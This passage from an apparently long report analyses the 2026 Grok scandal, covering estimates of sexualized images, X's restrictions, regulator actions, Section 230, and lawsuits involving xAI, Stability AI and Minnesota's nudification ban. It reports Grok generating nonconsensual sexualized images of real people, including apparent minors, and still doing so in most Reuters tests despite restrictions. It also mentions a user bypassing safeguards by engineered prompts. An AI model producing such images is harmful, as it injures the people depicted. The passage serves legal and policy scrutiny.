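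The figures for children are less certain. The Center identified 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample of 20,000, and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add more uncertainty. Vergnolle overstates the estimate by describing it as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, since the true number could be lower and a sexualized picture of a child in a swimsuit may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Bouchaud's widely quoted finding that 2 percent of images showed people who looked 18 or younger covers all kinds of images, including those of fully clothed people. When he examined that group by hand, he found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

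### X's restrictions and whether they worked

On January 8 (January 9 in Europe), X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users, who had made 22 percent of the images in its earlier data, now made virtually all of them. It objected that X was making money from the restriction and had left the capability in place. The change probably deterred casual users and tied requests to paying accounts, but anyone willing to pay could keep generating images.

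X announced a broader restriction the following week, saying that nobody, paying or not, could any longer prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Belanger's headline, in the version updated on January 14, was "Grok was finally updated to stop undressing women and children, X Safety says". The attribution to X Safety is important because later tests only partly confirmed the company's claim.

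AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. That was before or just as X made its announcement, so some of the drop may have come from the paywall or from changes X had not yet disclosed. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

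The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics reported that some of these images were far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. On January 19 the group was still finding material that appeared to show minors, which it reported to the French authorities.

Nine Reuters reporters also tested Grok directly by giving it photos of themselves and telling it that the people in them had not consented or were vulnerable. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. This result is compatible with AI Forensics' 10 percent figure because Reuters measured how often Grok fulfilled prohibited requests, while AI Forensics measured how common such pictures were among everything Grok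 posted on X. Restrictions can therefore make abusive images much rarer in public while still failing most of the time when tested.

### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia took the most drastic action, blocking Grok by January 12. Indian officials ordered X to take corrective action and threatened the company and its compliance officers with legal action. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that such a threat is serious because Indian rules require platforms to keep a responsible person in the country, whom the police can arrest.

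Elsewhere, regulators had to work out whether social media laws applied to a chatbot. Australia and Britain each have an Online Safety Act, and the European Union has the Digital Services Act. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the British Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search, so Ofcom (2026) said on February 3 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The same day, Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully.

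Ofcom's case has moved slowly. In February it announced a test of X and Grok using accounts run by its own researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It also found that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X. The company fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. On October 14 Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case to focus on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not yet decided whether X broke the law and planned another update before the end of the year.

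The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on January 26. The investigation is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, including through a special risk report before launch, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". These findings seem like a strong basis for a case, but the Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, and the US administration was pressing it to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

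California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14. Two weeks later it was still the only American law enforcement action over the images, according to DiResta and Szóka. Musk dismissed calls to restrict Grok as an attempt to "suppress free speech". DiResta and Szóka reply that X's own rules already banned such images, so removing them would only have meant enforcing those rules.

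The EU has since banned AI nudification under its AI Act, effective December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against making nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban applies to AI systems wherever people use them, whereas the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, as AI Forensics pointed out in January. Vergnolle still doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the ones it had. Enforcement of the new ban depends on national authorities, and a week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools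 takes effect*, 2026).

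## Who is held responsible for what an image model makes

When someone on X asked Grok to undress a stranger, xAI's model made the picture and X displayed it. xAI owns X, so one company both generated and hosted the image. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), though the lawsuits still call it xAI.

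The user is the easiest to blame. Publishing a fake nude can be a crime under the Take It Down Act, and making sexual images of a real child can violate child pornography laws. Victims can sue the user too, but they often don't know who typed the request, and few individuals could pay large damages. X, as the host, must remove images on request, but Section 230 protects it from most other claims over what users post. The law is least settled on whether a model maker is liable for what its system generates. Plaintiffs argue that xAI sold a defective product.

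### Section 230 and AI outputs

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. If a man makes a fake nude with software other than X's and posts it on X, he is the provider and X is protected from most civil claims. Section 230 does not protect a service from claims over its own content or from federal criminal prosecution.

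The argument for treating a Grok image as xAI's own content is that xAI's model generated the nude or half-dressed body, which was in neither the photo nor the user's short request. That seems to make xAI at least partly responsible.

xAI could reply that the user chose the victim and asked for the very thing that made the picture unlawful, while Grok merely followed instructions, as editing software does. A 2008 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California gives this argument some support. The court held that Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, lost its protection for discriminatory questions that it made users answer. It kept its protection for an open text box where they could write anything. The test was whether the site had contributed materially to what was allegedly illegal about the content.

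Although Grok's prompt box resembles the open text box on Roommates.com, Roommates.com displayed its users' own words, whereas Grok turned a short request into a realistic new picture, and the realism causes much of the harm. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, especially if Grok went further than the user asked. Still, Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* describes the law on holding companies accountable for such images as largely unsettled.

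Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. After a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, plaintiffs argued that social media companies had a duty to design reasonably safe products. A trial judge let their claims proceed, as Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies* explains. But in July 2025, a state appeals court reversed that decision in *Patterson v. Meta* (Lindley, 2025) and dismissed the complaint against the companies that had appealed. The design argument can therefore fail, but the Grok plaintiffs have one advantage because they are not suing over material that other people wrote.

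Courts have been more receptive to claims about chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim against Character Technologies, a chatbot maker, and rejected its argument that software can never be a product, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit over false statements its AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Both rulings only allowed the plaintiffs to continue their cases.

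### Whether the Take It Down Act reaches Grok

The Take It Down Act applies to X as a host but does not regulate what Grok generates. Since May 19, 2026, X has had to remove intimate images made by Grok, like any others, within 48 hours of a valid request. Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026) points out that the Act could not hold xAI liable for the January surge because that duty did not yet exist.

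Before the deadline, a reporter asked Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, how the removal rule might apply to Grok. He said the agency would have to wait for complaints and could then "go after" companies that had not removed the images, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026). X complies with the rule if it removes each picture on time, even if Grok then makes another. The rule also does little about pictures that people generate privately in Grok's app, because there is no public post to take down.

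The Act's definition of an intimate image is another obstacle. It covers exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses and female nipples, as well as sexually explicit conduct. Many of the January pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, so they probably fall outside both the removal rule and the criminal offense.

A prosecutor could argue that xAI itself published the more explicit pictures, because Grok's account posted them. But for this to be a crime, the publisher must act knowingly, and it would be hard to prove that xAI knew about a particular picture its software had posted automatically. The user who requested the picture is a more likely defendant, though a court would have to decide whether asking Grok to post something counts as publishing it.

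Baldocchi notes that the Take It Down Act also gives victims no right to damages. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act and sent it to the House. The bill would let victims collect $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit such deepfakes, but the wording Baldocchi quotes does not clearly cover a company like xAI.

### Ashley St. Clair's suit and xAI's countersuit

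Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok turned real photos of her, including some from her childhood, into sexual images. She says xAI did not take them down after she complained publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She also alleges that Grok promised to stop and then made more, and that the company retaliated by cutting off her income from X. Grok's promise was generated text, like its earlier "apology", so her complaints to the company are probably better evidence that xAI knew about the problem.

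MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that her claims include defective design, manufacturing and marketing, negligence and unjust enrichment. Baldocchi explains that the design claim requires the plaintiff to show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its risks. xAI's later restrictions suggest that a safer design was feasible, although courts limit the use of later fixes as evidence of a defect.

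xAI's response has focused on where the case belongs. The company moved it to federal court the same day and countersued in northern Texas, alleging that St. Clair had broken a user agreement that requires suits against xAI to be filed there, Newsday reported. The New York judge denied her request for immediate relief and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

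Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that by July 8 the judge had also refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to intervene. In Texas she has asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss xAI's countersuit, which she calls "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). xAI wants the countersuit to continue. None of these rulings decided whether Grok is defective or whether Section 230 protects xAI.

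### The proposed class actions

Three plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against xAI in northern California, asking to represent everyone with similar claims. They allege that people used Grok to make CSAM from the plaintiffs' photos. In July 2026, they added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

One of the new plaintiffs, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. The suit also alleges that xAI reported the matter to NCMEC but submitted only the original photo, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and an IP address. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes these claims, which, if true, would undercut any defense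 based on xAI's cooperation with the authorities.

The claims against Stability AI concern a model that others can download and change. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material and released it without adequate safeguards. They say it later weakened stronger guardrails because users complained, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026).

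Section 230 may matter less here because the plaintiffs are challenging how Stability AI trained and released its model, but causation looks harder to prove. xAI runs Grok and could have refused each request, whereas Stability AI could argue that someone else removed the safeguards and built the harmful app. The plaintiffs would have to show that Stability AI should have expected this and could have prevented it.

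In August another plaintiff filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. She alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then uses them to train Grok to make more, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. xAI would find it harder to blame users for the training, because a company chooses its own training data. But outsiders can't see that data, so she will probably need xAI's internal records to prove her claim. Neither this case nor the expanded one has gone to trial, and their claims about xAI and Stability AI remain allegations.

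A judge in a separate class action in San José has ruled on xAI's attempts to move such cases to Texas. Four people sued under pseudonyms over sexualized images made with Grok. xAI argued that the three who used X had clicked "Got it" on notices about updated terms, which require suits to be brought in northern Texas. It also asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings.

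The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. They added that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice of northern Texas was "a form of judge shopping", since X's headquarters are in a different district.

In late September, a California federal judge refused to pause or transfer what appears to be this case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. But KQED had reported that three judges in the same district had earlier enforced X's Texas clause. In a privacy case over Grok, another California judge found that its sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge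 Says*. The results seem to depend heavily on what each user saw and when.

### xAI's case against a user

xAI put forward the opposite theory of blame on July 14, 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make CSAM. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI says he engineered prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. Its terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children.

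xAI wants damages and also relies on an indemnification clause, which would make the man cover the cost of any suits his victims bring against the company. It points to its enforcement record as well, saying that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. Those figures are evidence that xAI acts against some abusers. They don't show how many requests its safeguards missed, or whether a safer design would have prevented the images in the first place.

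Even if the user is guilty, xAI may also be at fault, since courts often hold more than one party responsible for the same injury. An indemnification claim would shift the cost to the user only after victims had made xAI pay, and he is unlikely to be able to cover large judgments. The "engineered prompts" argument may be fair in his case, but it does little to explain why Grok fulfilled plain-language requests in January.

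xAI also faces suits by two Arkansas families and a British member of Parliament. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026).

### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota tried to stop the images from being made. A law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from nudifying images for users or letting users do it themselves. To "nudify" means to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part was that person's. The law also bans advertising such services, according to the Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology*.

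Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Nudification technology* that the ban exempts tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill from a human creator. This should protect ordinary photo-editing software. Victims can sue for damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 per violation. The ban covers pictures like Grok's bikini edits only if they show what the law defines as an "intimate part".

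xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees, although he condemns both Grok's behavior and nudify apps. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology policy site Techdirt, compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against distributing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it was narrow. It applied only to intentional distribution without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including for journalism, art and medical treatment.

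The new ban has no comparable limits. It applies even if an adult wants a nude version of her own photo and never shows it to anyone. Masnick notes that it isn't limited to images of minors, and he thinks a law limited to AI-generated CSAM might have survived. His objection is strongest for consenting adults, because their private pictures harm nobody.

When Governor Tim Walz signed the ban, he described its target as "fake, non-consensual intimate images", according to CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law*. That describes the harm well, but the ban does not depend on consent. In their July brief, the state's lawyers argued that the ban regulates a feature of a tool, not speech, and that any free-speech rights at stake belong to Grok's users. They also argued that the ban leaves room for parody, since it covers only images that people would believe are real.

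The brief's best argument may be procedural. xAI wants the court to strike down the law before the state has enforced it, so xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. CSAM and obscenity have no First Amendment protection, and the state says xAI offered no evidence of how common harmless uses are. But the brief goes too far when it cites the 2020 ruling as showing that nonconsensual sexual images are unprotected. The court in that case refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for them, and upheld the older law because of its limits.

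The state's free-speech argument is also in tension with the victims' lawsuits. Minnesota says users are the speakers and xAI only supplies a tool, but victims trying to overcome Section 230 need to show that xAI helped create the content. xAI has the reverse problem if it claims free-speech protection for Grok's pictures in one court and attributes them entirely to users in another. These positions can be reconciled, because the First Amendment can protect people who supply the means of speech, but a judge may ask both sides to explain them.

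District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification app law, first on July 31 and again on September 4. He found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on them. The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

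xAI appealed, and on October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports, so it is unclear whether the judges share Masnick's view of the law or simply disagreed with Frank about the delay.
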